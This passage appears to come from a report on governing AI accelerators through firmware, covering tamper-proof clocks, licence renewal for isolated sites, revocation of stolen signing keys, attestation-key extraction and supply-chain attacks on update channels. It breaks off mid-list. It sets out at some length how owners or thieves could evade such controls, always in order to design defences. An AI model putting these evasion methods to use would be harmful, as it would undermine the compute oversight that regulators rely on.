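Any expiry date needs a clock that the owner can't turn back. According to the IETF's *A Firmware Manifest Information Model* (2021), a secure local clock must only move forwards, even through power cuts and firmware updates.

Ordinary hardware often fails this test. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) builds a time service for small processors that use RISC-V, an openly published instruction set. The service reads a counter of ticks since the last restart. Any firmware at the processor's highest privilege level can set that counter to any value. Such a counter can measure the time between two events while the chip stays on, but it can't provide the date.

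Even a protected clock can go backwards. *A Hybrid Edge-Cloud Architecture for Low-Latency Entitlement Verification in Resource-Constrained Devices* (2026) reports that, during deployment, clocks without a battery sometimes went back to their factory date after a complete loss of power, which could make an expired permission valid again. The developers had each device store the time of its last successful contact with the server. If the clock shows a time earlier than that at start-up, the device must get the correct time from the network.

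An isolated accelerator with this protection would stay halted after a power cut until somebody brought it a signed statement of the time. The statement would have to include a fresh random number, as in attestation, but here the chip would supply the number.

The chip could instead resume its clock from the last saved time. But if it saved the time only once an hour, an owner could keep cutting the power after 59 minutes and restarting from the same saved time. The licence would never expire, and the work would survive because training jobs also save their progress. The chip can prevent this by saving a time one hour ahead of its clock before it accepts any work. An owner who restarted it often would then use up the licence faster.

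That clock stops while the chip is off, so an owner could store accelerators for two years and then use them with their licences and old rules intact. A battery-powered clock would keep counting, but the chip would have to treat a dead or missing battery as an expired licence, and the owner might try to slow the clock. Petrie, discussing usage meters, suggests comparing several readings for consistency, and says a failed check would have to carry a real penalty, such as the loss of the remaining allowance. The same approach could protect battery-powered clocks, since slowing several by exactly the same proportion is harder than slowing one.

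### Challenge and response by hand

A chip doesn't need to keep track of the date if it requests each licence itself. In the design from *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, each licence-checking block generates a random number. Somebody takes the numbers to the issuer, who signs a licence for each one, and the owner brings the licences back. Each licence works only for its own number, so the owner can't collect licences before the chip requests them. Each block starts with an allowance of zero when the power comes on, and needs no permanent memory.

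In the published design, the allowance falls with each operation, so a chip left on but idle would keep it. The chip could close this loophole by counting clock ticks from the moment it generated the random number. It could then refuse to run more than 30 days after its request, without knowing the date. A power cut would erase both the random number and the count, so the owner would gain nothing by restarting the chip.

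The disadvantage is that data has to leave the site at every renewal. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* puts the amount at about 10 kB and acknowledges that this may worry operators of isolated data centres. The figure is presumably for one chip, since a thousand 128-bit numbers take up 16 kB. A data centre with 8,000 accelerators would then send out about 80 MB each time. Security staff couldn't usefully inspect it, because random numbers look like encrypted secrets. At one renewal a day, a spy would need about 34 years to smuggle out a terabyte of model weights this way, but could send passwords or a chip design on the first day. A simpler design with one random number per chip would reduce the 80 MB to 128 kB, still enough for passwords.

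Restarts also lose chip time. A firmware update that needs a restart erases the allowance, and the chip can't generate its new random number until after the restart, so the courier can't bring the firmware and the matching licences on the same trip. If the second trip took a day, 8,000 chips would lose 192,000 chip-hours, twelve times as many as in a two-hour installation.

One solution is to answer the requests inside the site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests letting a small, known set of the site's own chips approve licence requests while an outside verifier monitors all communication with those chips. The verifier would see every approval but couldn't refuse one. If the regulator needed to refuse requests, it could install its own sealed signing device, which would receive the current minimum version through a diode. The device would need a trustworthy clock,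 but protecting one clock is easier than protecting 8,000. Because the device would hold a signing key in the owner's building, that key should work only for that site's chips.

| Method | Clock needed | What leaves the site at each renewal | How an owner might prolong the old rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metered licence | A cycle counter | Nothing, or proof that earlier licences were used | Save licences, or leave chips idle |
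| Dated licence | A calendar clock that survives power cuts | Nothing | Stop the clock or turn it back |
| Licence for a random number | A tick counter, if the licence has a time limit | One random number per chip or per block | Renew just before the rule changes |
| Update lifetime | A calendar clock that survives power cuts | Nothing | Stop the clock or turn it back |

### What proof can leave a secret site

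Compulsory updates reduce the need for proof that chips have been updated. A regulator that trusts the chips' clocks and licence checks knows, without a report from the site, that by a certain date every licensed chip either runs version 8 or has stopped. Another government may not trust the clocks and checks as much, particularly if the state that runs the chips could have tampered with them.

Ordinary attestation can work across an air gap if somebody carries the verifier's random number in and the signed reports out. At an assumed 500 bytes each, reports from 8,000 accelerators would total 4 MB. The reports would reveal how many accelerators the site has and which ones, information a military site may guard as closely as its work. A malicious chip could also hide data in its signatures, because many signature schemes use a random number that the chip could choose.

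To release less information, the site could have a machine that both sides trusted check all 8,000 reports inside the building and issue one signed statement that every chip had passed, though agreeing on the machine would be the hard part. For detailed records of computation, Petrie and Aarne suggest either keeping the logs on site unless an incident requires them, as with an aircraft's flight recorder, or releasing them after a delay. Firmware records could follow the same schedule. With a nine-month delay, a rival would learn in December that all the chips had moved to version 8 in March, which would be too late to stop a violation but early enough to respond to one.

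Whether someone would accept such proof depends on their access. A domestic regulator can send security-cleared inspectors to watch the reports being generated. A foreign government probably can't, so it would want to supply the random number itself and have some confidence in how the chips were manufactured. It would also want to know whether any accelerators are missing from the list, which it can't learn from the listed ones' reports.

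It is much easier to check from outside a building that chips are off than to check what rules they follow. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers an operator that cuts power to its chips to prove they aren't in a large training run. Outsiders could probably confirm this from the site's electricity use, knowledge of its backup generators and perhaps thermal imaging. If only some chips were unplugged, they might need cameras or an inspection. But power readings can't show which firmware is running, because a 1,000-chip job under the old limit could use about as much electricity as two 500-chip jobs under the new one. A state that wouldn't release attestation reports could still offer to leave the disputed chips unplugged.

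### How long a licence should last

A short licence brings new rules into force quickly but needs more deliveries and leaves less time to deal with a failure. Suppose owners renew dated licences halfway through. If the issuer fails just as a renewal is due, half the licence remains:

| Licence valid for | Longest an owner can ignore a new rule | Deliveries a year | Longest outage that stops no chips |
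|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | 730 | 12 hours |
| 7 days | 7 days | 104 | 3.5 days |
| 30 days | 30 days | 24 | 15 days |
| 90 days | 90 days | 8 | 45 days |

Renewing earlier would protect honest owners from longer outages, up to the full length of the licence. A dishonest owner can also ignore the issuer for as long as chips can run without it.

The issuer's workload is manageable for simple designs. A million chips with seven-day licences, renewed halfway through, would need about 286,000 signatures a day, or just over three a second. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* uses an example with 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips and two licences per block per day, which comes to two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. Either rate requires automatic signing, so the licence key would have to be on a working server rather than in a safe. It should therefore be separate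 from the keys that approve firmware.

For broken connections, the same paper recommends licences that last for days, with satellite links or physically transported storage devices as emergency alternatives. At an isolated site without a diode, physical transport is the normal method, so a late courier has the same effect as an outage. Chandra and colleagues require that a running system never depend on reaching the authority that issues its licences. A licence stored on the chip meets that requirement until it expires.

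Military sites have the strongest reasons to object. In a war, when a commander most needs the chips to keep running, couriers are more likely to be late and the issuer's offices may be a target. A foreign issuer could also withhold licences deliberately. For national security work, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* recommends data centres that run finished AI models with limited connectivity, restricted physical access and fixed software. Compulsory updates conflict with fixed software, and security staff may object because every release would change a system they had already examined. Petrie does not explain, for either design, how licences or firmware would pass a classified network's own checks.

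Such a site would probably find a 90-day update lifetime with delivery through a diode easiest to accept, since no data would leave and the site would need only eight deliveries a year. The approvers would have to accept that a new rule might take three months to reach the chips, even when it fixed a flaw the owner already knew how to exploit.

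## Revoking a compromised key

Licences and update lifetimes can force a new rule on an owner only while the right people control the signing keys. If a thief copies a private key, chips and verifiers can't distinguish the thief's signatures from genuine ones. Revoking the key means making chips and verifiers stop accepting the matching public key. This is easy for verifiers, because their operators can add the key to a list of revoked keys within minutes. It is harder for chips, because an owner who has obtained the stolen key can block the revocation message.

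### What a thief can do with each key

| Key | What a thief can do | Who must stop accepting it | Recovery without new hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root key | Authorise any signing key, and so any firmware | Every chip | Only if the chip has a spare root key |
| Firmware-signing key | Sign firmware that lacks the rules | Every chip | Yes, if the root key can authorise a replacement and the chip can bar the old key |
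| Licence-signing key | Issue unlimited licences | Every chip | Yes, if the owner installs new firmware |
| A chip's attestation key | Forge reports in that chip's name | Verifiers | Only if the chip can get a new key that the thief can't extract |

Losing the root key would be the most dangerous, but it is also the easiest key to guard because its holder needs it only to authorise new signing keys. The firmware-signing key is harder to guard because the chipmaker uses it for every release. Petrie notes that an attacker doesn't need to steal this key if an employee of the chipmaker is willing to add a backdoor to the firmware or prepare a modified version. If the chipmaker discovers this, it can use the anti-rollback counter to block the bad release. It needs to revoke the key only if the employee might have signed something else with it.

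Revoking a stolen licence-signing key is difficult because a chip owner who has the key can avoid the necessary firmware update. Petrie's design stores the regulator's public key in the firmware, so replacing that key requires an update. A chip that missed the update would normally run out of licences and stop, but an owner with the stolen key can sign licences that accept the old firmware. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence, or a fraction of them such as two-thirds, which is k-of-n approval applied to licences. An update lifetime controlled by a different key would also help, because the old firmware would expire however many licences the owner forged.

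Revoking an attestation key doesn't require sending anything to the chip, because the key belongs to that chip alone and only verifiers check its reports. It is unclear whether verifiers could ever trust the chip again, since an owner who extracted the first key could probably extract a replacement. The chipmaker's own key for certifying attestation keys is more valuable to a thief, who could use it to vouch for accelerators that don't exist.

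### Four key slots

The simplest way to recover from the loss of a root key is to build in spare keys. Microchip's *Key Revocation of Code Signing Public Keys* describes a design for devices without a network connection. The manufacturer stores several public keys in memory that nobody can change, next to a table that marks the ones the device should no longer accept. Each firmware file indicates which key signed it. The manufacturer fixes the number of replacement keys at the factory.

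Suppose an accelerator has four such slots, and the table consists of four fuses. The chipmaker signs everything with key 1 and keeps the private halves of keys 2, 3 and 4 in separate vaults. If somebody steals key 1, the chipmaker signs a clean release with key 2. The chip installs and tests that release before burning the fuse for slot 1, just as it tests a release before raising its anti-rollback counter. The recovery program also needs a signature from key 2 before the fuse is burned, or revoking key 1 will disable it along with the thief's firmware.

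| Revoked | Still valid | What the chipmaker can do after another theft |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Switch to key 2 |
| 1 | 2, 3, 4 | Switch to key 3 |
| 1, 2 | 3, 4 | Switch to key 4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 | Leave the thief's key valid, or disable the chip |
| All four | None | Nothing, because the chip can't start any firmware |

Four slots therefore allow three replacements. If someone then steals key 4, the approvers must either leave it valid, which lets the thief sign firmware that the chips will run, or revoke it, which leaves the chips unable to run any firmware.

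A stolen key must not be able to revoke the others. If any valid key could burn any fuse, a thief with key 1 could burn the fuses for keys 2, 3 and 4. The chipmaker could still sign updates with its own copy of key 1, but it could never revoke the thief's copy without disabling the chip.

The chip could prevent this by ranking the slots and letting each key disable only lower-numbered ones. A thief with key 1 could then disable nothing, and the chipmaker would keep all three replacements. Key 4 could still disable the other three, so it needs the safest vault. Alternatively, the chip could require two other keys to approve each revocation. No single stolen key could then disable anything, but the last two keys could never be revoked, because each would have only one other key to approve it. Four slots would therefore allow two replacements instead of three. Ranking is probably better for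 a chip with few slots, since key 4 can stay in its vault until key 3 has to be revoked.

Neither rule works if firmware can burn the fuses directly, because the thief's firmware would ignore the rule. In Microchip's design, only the start-up code can write to the table.

The anti-rollback counter can't replace key revocation. Someone who stole the signing key could give malicious firmware the highest possible security version, and a chip that installed it would burn every fuse in its counter. The counter could then never block that firmware, but revoking the key still could.

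Nvidia's product brief for the H100, as Petrie quotes it, lists key revocation among the functions of the security device that checks the GPU's firmware. The quoted passage doesn't specify how many spare keys there are or who can revoke one, and a regulator would need to know both.

### PC makers whose keys leaked

PC makers have already had such keys stolen. Intel's Boot Guard checks PC firmware at start-up using the manufacturer's own key, whose hash the manufacturer burns into fuses. In May 2023 the PC maker MSI acknowledged a breach in which a ransomware group had taken source code and private keys. According to *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023), by the firmware security company Binarly, the leak included keys for signing the firmware of 57 products and Boot Guard keys for 166. An earlier report, Duo's *Intel BootGuard Firmware Signing Keys Found in MSI Data Leak*, gives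 the Boot Guard figure as 116. Binarly found no sign that the intruders had planted malicious code in MSI's firmware, but it warned that revoking such keys can take years and that some designs make it impossible.

Two years later, Matrosov and Pagani (2025) explained in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* that devices were still vulnerable to old leaks because nobody can change the hash in the fuses. They also describe a 2022 leak from a company that makes PCs for Lenovo, and another discovered in March 2025, when Boot Guard keys were found in a firmware update package from the laptop maker Clevo. Binarly had also found the 2022 keys in use on Intel and Supermicro devices, so a leak at one company exposed the customers of others.

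PKfail, which became public in July 2024, went better because manufacturers could replace the key. PCs that follow UEFI, the industry standard for start-up firmware, have a master key called the Platform Key. The firmware supplier AMI gave PC makers test versions of this key, and some makers shipped them in finished products even though the certificates were marked "DO NOT TRUST". The private half of one test key later appeared on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, in a file protected by a four-character password. Binarly's *PKfail* counts almost 900 affected devices and 22 test keys. More than 10% of the firmware images in Binarly's collection had the flaw, the oldest from May 2012 and the newest from June 2024.

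CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, recommends firmware updates in its advisory *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) and links to a tool for replacing the key. Supermicro told the centre it had fixed its latest firmware. Intel replied that it no longer supported the affected products, so their owners could not expect an update from Intel. Matrosov and Pagani report that 1,380 of the 13,125 firmware images submitted to Binarly's free checking service contained untrusted keys. By October 2025 they had found almost no new firmware with the flaw.

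A governed accelerator can't use the PC's replaceable master key as is, because UEFI lets the platform's owner install that key. An accelerator's owner could then replace the approvers with itself. Fixed key slots with spares avoid this, but the spares can run out.

### Revocation lists

A list of revoked keys in rewritable memory can hold many more entries than a row of fuses, and it can also include individual bad files. UEFI uses two lists. One contains the signers and files that the PC may run, and the other contains those it must refuse. According to Microsoft (2025), the Platform Key authorises one or more Key Enrollment Keys, and anyone who holds a Key Enrollment Key can change both lists. On most PCs, Microsoft holds one of these keys and supplies the list of what to refuse.

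A revocation list protects only the machines that receive it. In July 2024 Microsoft published an update to its list that blocked software known to allow a Secure Boot bypass. The UEFI Forum, the standard's governing body, kept a separate copy of the list for everyone else. Matrosov and Pagani found that this copy lacked the new entries for about six months while the bypass method was public. The delay was accidental, and the companies involved all wanted the update.

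An accelerator's owner could cause the same delay on purpose by supplying an outdated list. The list therefore needs a version number in protected memory, as a ruleset does, and each new operating licence should specify the oldest list with which it is valid.

### Certificates that expire

Short-lived certificates remove the need for a revocation list. The root key stays offline in a vault except four times a year, when its holders use it to sign a certificate that authorizes a particular key to sign firmware for the next 90 days. If somebody steals the signing key, the root key's holders don't renew its certificate, so the thief can use the key for at most 90 days, and about 45 on average. Arm's boot guide treats this delegated signing as optional.

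Expiring certificates require a trustworthy clock on the chip, and the designers have to decide what an expired certificate blocks. If the chip only refuses to install firmware with an expired certificate, firmware signed with a stolen key keeps running once it is installed. If the chip also refuses to run firmware with an expired certificate, honest owners need a newly signed copy every quarter, which amounts to an update lifetime.

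Criminals used stolen Nvidia keys to exploit a Windows compatibility rule for old drivers. Nvidia (2022) became aware of an intrusion on 23 February 2022. The intruders published two of its code-signing certificates with their private keys. One had been valid from September 2011 to September 2014, the other from 27 July 2015 to 26 July 2018. HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* reported that criminals could still use them because Windows accepted drivers signed with expired certificates. The compatibility rule dates from when Microsoft (2016) began to require its own signature on new drivers. It exempted drivers signed with certificates issued before 29 July 2015, two days after the start date of Nvidia's second certificate.

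Nvidia's notice advised customers not to trust any certificate after its expiry date, but Windows was still trusting expired ones. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* (2022) reported that administrators should write their own blocking rules, while a security consultant it quoted expected Microsoft to add the certificates to its revocation list soon. These certificates covered Windows software, not GPU firmware. But a chip can't determine a signature's date from the signature alone, so any exemption for old signatures also covers new ones that a thief backdates.

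Expiry dates also have no effect if nothing checks them. Intel signs a component that checks some of a PC's most privileged code, and Matrosov and Pagani found that 68% of the certificates they had collected for it had expired. They don't consider this a vulnerability, but an accelerator that relied on expiry to stop someone with a stolen key would have to reject expired certificates.

### Replacing keys on schedule

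Microsoft's replacement of its 2011 Secure Boot certificates is the largest planned change of this kind, and no theft prompted it. All Windows PCs had carried the same set since Windows introduced Secure Boot. Microsoft says the certificate that authorises changes to the two lists expires on 24 June 2026, the one for other companies' start-up software on 27 June, and the one for Windows itself on 19 October. It issued the replacements in 2023, leaving about three years for the changeover.

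From 20 October 2025, Microsoft returned two signed copies of each program that other companies submitted, one under the 2011 certificate and one under its 2023 replacement, so suppliers could serve both old and updated machines. Most ordinary PCs were due to receive the new certificates automatically. In its *Windows Server Secure Boot playbook for certificates expiring in 2026*, Microsoft told administrators to install them by hand on servers that didn't already have them.

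A PC that misses the certificate change still starts and gets ordinary Windows updates, but it can no longer receive new revocation lists or fixes to its early start-up software. This is sensible for a hospital's PCs, but owners of governed accelerators could skip the change so that nobody could revoke anything on their chips once the old certificate expired. The certificate that authorises revocations should therefore have no expiry date, or the chip should halt when it expires.

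### Dividing the signing work

The Update Framework, the open specification for software updates, divides signing among four roles so that one stolen key does limited damage:

- The root role signs the list of keys for all four roles. Its keys stay offline.
- The targets role signs the hashes of the files that a machine may install.
- The snapshot role signs a list of which descriptions are current, so that nobody can mix old ones with new ones.
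- The timestamp role signs a short statement, perhaps daily, that identifies the newest snapshot. Its key sits on a working server because it signs so often.

A thief with only the timestamp key can hide new releases until the other signed metadata expires, but can't make a machine install forged firmware. If the thief has only the targets key instead, they can sign malicious firmware, but machines will reject it because the current snapshot doesn't list it. The thief would also need the snapshot and timestamp keys to get it installed.

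To recover, the root's holders sign a new list containing new keys. The machine needs no separate list of revoked keys, because a key that isn't on the current list has no authority. But the machine must store the version number of the newest list, or its owner could restore the old list that contains the stolen key.

On an accelerator, the approvers would fill the targets role. The licence issuer would roughly fill the timestamp role, since its key is also kept on a working server and each licence states the oldest firmware it allows.

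A thief with the snapshot and timestamp keys could sign statements with very high version numbers, causing machines to reject later legitimate ones as out of date. The Update Framework recovers from this by having machines discard the stored numbers when the root replaces those keys. A chip can't discard a number burned into fuses, so these fast-changing numbers should be stored in rewritable memory.

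### How long a stolen key remains useful

Suppose the approvers revoke a stolen firmware-signing key that 100,000 chips accept. Of these, 80,000 are connected and update at an even rate over seven days. The other 20,000 are isolated and update when their 90-day licences expire, and the expiry dates are spread evenly. Each day that a chip still accepts the key counts as one chip-day of exposure.

The connected chips wait 3.5 days on average, which gives 80,000 × 3.5 = 280,000 chip-days. The isolated chips wait 45 days on average, which gives 20,000 × 45 = 900,000 chip-days. The isolated fifth of the chips therefore accounts for 76% of all chip-days.

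| Case | Connected chips | Isolated chips | Total chip-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 280,000 | 900,000 | 1,180,000 |
| Connected chips update within one day | 40,000 | 900,000 | 940,000 |
| Isolated chips have 30-day licences | 280,000 | 300,000 | 580,000 |
| Nobody notices the theft for 12 days | 1,240,000 | 1,140,000 | 2,380,000 |

Rushing the update to the connected chips cuts the exposure by about a fifth but risks a faulty update on 80,000 machines. Shortening the isolated chips' licences to 30 days cuts it by about half but requires three times as many deliveries.

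Slow detection can outweigh both. Every day before anybody notices the theft adds 100,000 chip-days, so a 12-day delay doubles the total. Real delays have been far longer. The private key behind PKfail appeared on GitHub in January 2023, according to Matrosov and Pagani, and Binarly noticed it in 2024. A year's delay here would add 36.5 million chip-days, about 31 times the exposure from the whole rollout. Spending money on detecting thefts, or on replacing signing keys every few months even when no theft is known, would probably reduce exposure more than spending it on faster delivery.

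The figure for isolated chips also assumes that the licence key is safe. If the thief also has that key, those chips never have to update.

### Owners who already run the thief's firmware

These totals assume that every chip eventually rejects the stolen key, but an owner can prevent that. Suppose the owner of 1,000 accelerators installs firmware signed with the stolen key before the approvers revoke it. The start-up code would reject that firmware once the fuse for the key's slot was burned, but burning the fuse takes a signed command. The owner doesn't deliver the command, and the firmware doesn't fetch it and can skip the licence check. Those 1,000 chips add 365,000 chip-days of exposure a year, and after a little over three years they exceed the exposure of the entire rollout.

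No revocation method avoids this, because they all need the chip to receive something or keep checking something, and the thief's firmware can prevent both. A licence check in separate circuits that firmware can't alter would still stop the chip, but that requires new hardware. On existing designs, the remaining defences are attestation and inspection.

Attestation can reveal the thief's firmware if the start-up code computes the firmware's hash and signs the report with a key that the firmware can't read. If the firmware can use the attestation key freely, it can report the hash of a genuine release instead of its own. An owner may also send no report, and inspectors then have to look for the missing chips.

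### Attestation keys taken from trusted machines

The TEE.fail attack, published in October 2025, weakened this last line of defence. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted an attestation key from an Intel server processor by observing traffic between the processor and its memory. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. The machine was fully up to date and passed Intel's checks as trusted. With the key, they could sign false reports about what any computer was running.

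They also presented an Nvidia attestation report from a different computer as their own. This let them pass Nvidia's check while running GPU work without any of the protections the report described. The key came from the server's processor, not the GPU, so the demonstration doesn't show that anyone can extract an H100's key. A verifier still needs proof that the GPU report and the server report come from the same machine, and it can't rely on the server's processor for that proof.

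Intel told the researchers that it couldn't fix the memory encryption in current processors by updating their low-level code. Neither Intel nor AMD, whose processors are also affected, plans to issue a fix, according to SC Media. An accelerator's owner has physical access to it, and both companies say their protections were never meant to withstand someone with that access.

Revoking an extracted attestation key is simple once a verifier knows which key it is, but false reports signed with it look normal. The Hacker News' *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025) quotes the researchers as saying some of the keys came from "fully updated machines in trusted status". A verifier might notice that two computers were using the same identity, for example if their restart counts disagreed, but a careful owner would avoid this by keeping the genuine machine switched off.

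Chuang and colleagues describe how some services that depended on these reports have since begun to check where the processor is, or to accept only particular processors in buildings they consider secure. That works for a cloud customer who trusts the cloud company. A regulator who doesn't trust the owner would have to secure the building with seals, cameras or regular visits, and much of the assurance would then come from the inspection.

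### Retiring an algorithm

A key can also fail without being stolen. Google researchers found that AMD processors checked updates to their lowest-level code using an example key from a US government standard. According to Matrosov and Pagani, AMD had used that key from its first generation of Zen processors to at least the fourth. The flaw let attackers create updates that the processors accepted. Issuing a new signing key wouldn't have fixed it, because the check itself was weak.

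A large quantum computer would cause the same problem on a much bigger scale, because it could calculate private keys from public keys for RSA and elliptic curves, the signature methods most chips use today. Spare slots wouldn't help much if all four used the same method, since an attacker could break each key as soon as the chipmaker published it.

The US National Security Agency's guidance for national security systems, CNSA 2.0, gives firmware signing priority in the move to quantum-resistant signatures. First issued in 2022, it asked suppliers to start the move immediately, prefer these signatures by 2025, and use only them by 2030. An accelerator sold in 2026 could still be useful after 2030. For firmware, the guidance recommends LMS and XMSS, two methods based only on hashes, and also allows ML-DSA-87, a newer general-purpose method.

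LMS suits firmware because it relies on well-understood mathematics and has small public keys. But each key can make only a fixed number of signatures, and the signer must record which parts of the key have been used. Signing twice with the same part can let an attacker forge signatures, so an approver who restores an old backup could compromise the key by accident. The limit on signatures, which ML-DSA does not have, also makes LMS a poor fit for licences. The largest standard LMS tree provides about 33.5 million signatures. If a million chips each renewed their seven-day licences halfway through, the issuer would sign about 286,000 licences a day and use up the tree in about four months.

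ML-DSA's keys are large, however. Microchip lists an ML-DSA-87 public key at 2,592 bytes, compared with 133 for a key on P-521, a common elliptic curve. Storing four ML-DSA-87 keys would take about 83,000 fuses. Microchip's solution is to store only a hash of each key in the fuses and put the full key in the firmware file. The start-up code hashes the supplied key and compares the result with the stored hashes. Four 384-bit hashes take 1,536 fuses, whatever the signature method. Storing only hashes also helps protect spare keys, because a quantum computer can't attack a public key that nobody has published.

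The code that checks signatures is a bigger obstacle than storage. On most designs the first check runs from read-only memory, so if it was built to check only elliptic-curve signatures, no update can add ML-DSA to it. An update could add a quantum-resistant check to a later stage of start-up, but the chip would still accept that update based on an elliptic-curve signature, and an attacker who could forge one could remove the new check. PC firmware is at an early stage of the move to quantum-resistant signatures. Matrosov and Pagani describe discussions and a few proofs of concept, and expect updating every component to take years.

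The safest course for new accelerators is to include both kinds of check from the start and require every release to pass both. An attacker would then have to break two unrelated methods. If one method failed, the approvers could burn a fuse that makes the chip rely on the other alone. That fuse needs the same protection as the key slots, since an attacker who could burn it would switch off whichever method was still sound.

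## Attacks that use the update channel

Safe keys and sound signature methods don't protect a chip if an attacker can get malicious firmware signed with the genuine key or make the chip accept unsigned firmware. The update channel is an attractive target because one successful attack can reach every chip.

Suppose, using invented figures, that it costs $10,000 in labour and ruined hardware to physically remove the rules from one accelerator, and $10 million to break into the chipmaker's release process. Below 1,000 chips, the physical attack is cheaper. For 100,000 chips it would cost $1 billion, while the attack on the channel would still cost $10 million, or $100 per chip. Each chip sold therefore makes the channel a more valuable target without making it harder to attack.

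How soon anyone notices an attack depends on what the attacker wants. If a hostile state sends firmware that disables its rivals' accelerators, the rivals will know within minutes. Firmware that copies model weights might go unnoticed for months. If the firmware removes the 500-chip limit, the owner running it has good reason not to report it.

| Point of entry | What the attacker gains | How the attack might show | Main defence |
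|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | A hidden flaw in every copy | Reviewers find the flaw, or somebody exploits it | Independent review |
| Build system | Malicious firmware from clean source code | A second build has a different hash | Reproducible builds |
| Signing service | A valid signature on any file | A signature matches no approved release | Hardware-held keys and several approvers |
| Delivery | A choice of who receives which release | One site has a file that nobody else has | A public log |
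| Code that reads the update | Control of the chip, or a crash, without any key | Unexplained crashes | A small, heavily tested reader |
| Signature check | Forged firmware that passes | Attestation shows an unknown hash | A second check that works differently |

### Source code and the build system

Someone who can edit the source code, such as a spy on the chipmaker's staff, can add a flaw that looks like an honest mistake. For example, the link counter might reset under a rare condition that only the attacker knows. Everyone who builds the firmware from that source gets the same flaw, and every signature on it is genuine.

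Independent review is the main defence, and it works best when there is little code to read. Petrie and Aarne's design requirements include no backdoors for surveillance or control, no deliberate flaws that would let insiders evade the rules, and a way for third parties to verify that the system works as expected. They warn that firmware on a proprietary chip may be harder to audit than a dedicated processor. They suggest publishing the design of the governance block while keeping the rest of the accelerator secret. Even then, reviewers can miss a subtle flaw, and they need access to code that chipmakers normally keep secret.

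Reviewing the source code doesn't help if an attacker changes the firmware afterwards. An attacker can do this through the build system, the machines that turn source code into the file a chip runs. Attackers reached customers of SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion software monitors corporate networks, by putting malware on its build system. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* states that they never modified its source code repository. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis of the malware, describes how it replaced one source file with a backdoored version while Orion was being built, then restored the original. The attackers also added safeguards to keep builds from failing, since a failed build would have made the developers investigate.

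The intruders had been inside SolarWinds' systems for at least nine months before a test run in October 2019, and the backdoor went out in releases from March to June 2020. The security company FireEye discovered it only while investigating a breach of its own, according to NetSec.News. SC Media reports that two earlier customer support inquiries turned out to be related to the attack.

Up to 18,000 customers downloaded the affected versions, but SolarWinds estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of them. Customers who had installed Orion on servers without internet access were safe because the backdoor couldn't contact its controllers. Isolating accelerators would also protect them against remote spying, but not against firmware that removes a limit or shuts the chip down on a set date, since neither requires contact with the attacker.

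Reproducible builds are the best defense against this kind of attack. Two machines can turn the same source code into slightly different files, for example because each file includes the time of the build. Developers can remove such differences by using the same tools, settings and dates for every build, so that anyone who builds the same source gets an identical file with the same hash. Each approver then builds the firmware on its own machines and signs only if its hash matches the chipmaker's, which it would not if someone had inserted a backdoor on the chipmaker's build server.

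SolarWinds adopted a version of this after the attack. It now builds its software in three separate environments, each with its own credentials, and compares the results, so an intruder would have to repeat the attack in all three. But customers have to trust SolarWinds to make the comparison, so approvers under different governments would give stronger evidence.

A matching hash proves only that the firmware was built from the source code, so the check won't detect a flaw in the source. It also won't detect a flaw in the compiler, the program that translates source code into firmware, if every approver uses the same compromised copy. To run the check, the approvers need the complete source code and build tools, which a chipmaker may refuse to give to five governments.

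### The signing service and its staff

An attacker who controls the signing service doesn't need to tamper with the build, because the service can put a valid signature on any file. This seems to have happened to the computer maker ASUS in 2018, when attackers distributed malicious versions of ASUS Live Update, the tool that installs drivers and firmware on its laptops. The files came from ASUS's official domain and had valid signatures, according to Kaspersky's *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019).

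Kaspersky found the malicious code on the computers of more than 57,000 of its users. The code checked each computer's network hardware addresses against a list and did nothing more unless one matched. Kaspersky extracted over 600 targeted addresses from more than 200 samples. Two users had posted on Reddit about suspicious ASUS updates in June and September 2018, but Kaspersky didn't discover the attack until January 2019.

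Kaspersky couldn't establish how the attackers obtained the signatures. They had probably copied ASUS's certificates or taken over a machine where the certificates were installed. The genuine ASUS files that Kaspersky examined used a stricter type of certificate with hardware requirements, and Kaspersky believes the attackers had no access to the device that signed with it.

This is reasonable evidence for keeping keys in hardware, but the hardware didn't protect users because their computers also accepted the weaker certificates. A governed chip should therefore accept only keys that have never existed outside a signing device. Revoking the weaker certificates was difficult because ASUS had used them to sign at least 3,000 legitimate files. A month after Kaspersky reported the attack, ASUS was still signing new software with one of them.

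Storing the key in hardware stops a thief from copying it but not from using it in place, as the attack on Red Hat in 2008 showed. The signing device will sign whatever an authorised request contains. The chipmaker can require two employees to approve each request, so that a corrupt employee would need an accomplice. With k-of-n approval, even two corrupt employees of the chipmaker couldn't release firmware alone. The device can also count its signatures, and a count of 41 when only 40 releases exist would need explaining.

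Such attacks may become cheaper, since much of the hypothetical $10 million would pay for skilled people's time, and AI systems could take over some of their work. Defenders can use the same systems to find flaws first, but it would still be unwise to assume that an attack will cost as much in the fifth year of a chip's life as in the first. The protection of keys on offline devices should weaken least, because an attacker would still need physical access.

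### Delivery and secret releases

An attacker who controls the delivery servers but has no signing key can only withhold genuine releases or supply old ones. An attacker who also has a signed malicious release can choose exactly who receives it. ASUS (2019) attributed its incident to an attack on its Live Update servers aimed at "a very small and specific user group". But the malicious file also went to tens of thousands of other people, which gave researchers plenty of copies to study. If the attackers had sent it only to their 600 or so targets, Kaspersky might never have seen a copy.

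A public log makes such a narrow release hard to hide. The log is a list of the hashes of every signed release, to which its operator can add entries but from which nobody can remove them unnoticed. Websites' certificates already go into logs of this kind, and major browsers reject certificates that lack evidence of logging. For firmware, it would work like this:

1. The chipmaker submits the hash of each signed release to the log.
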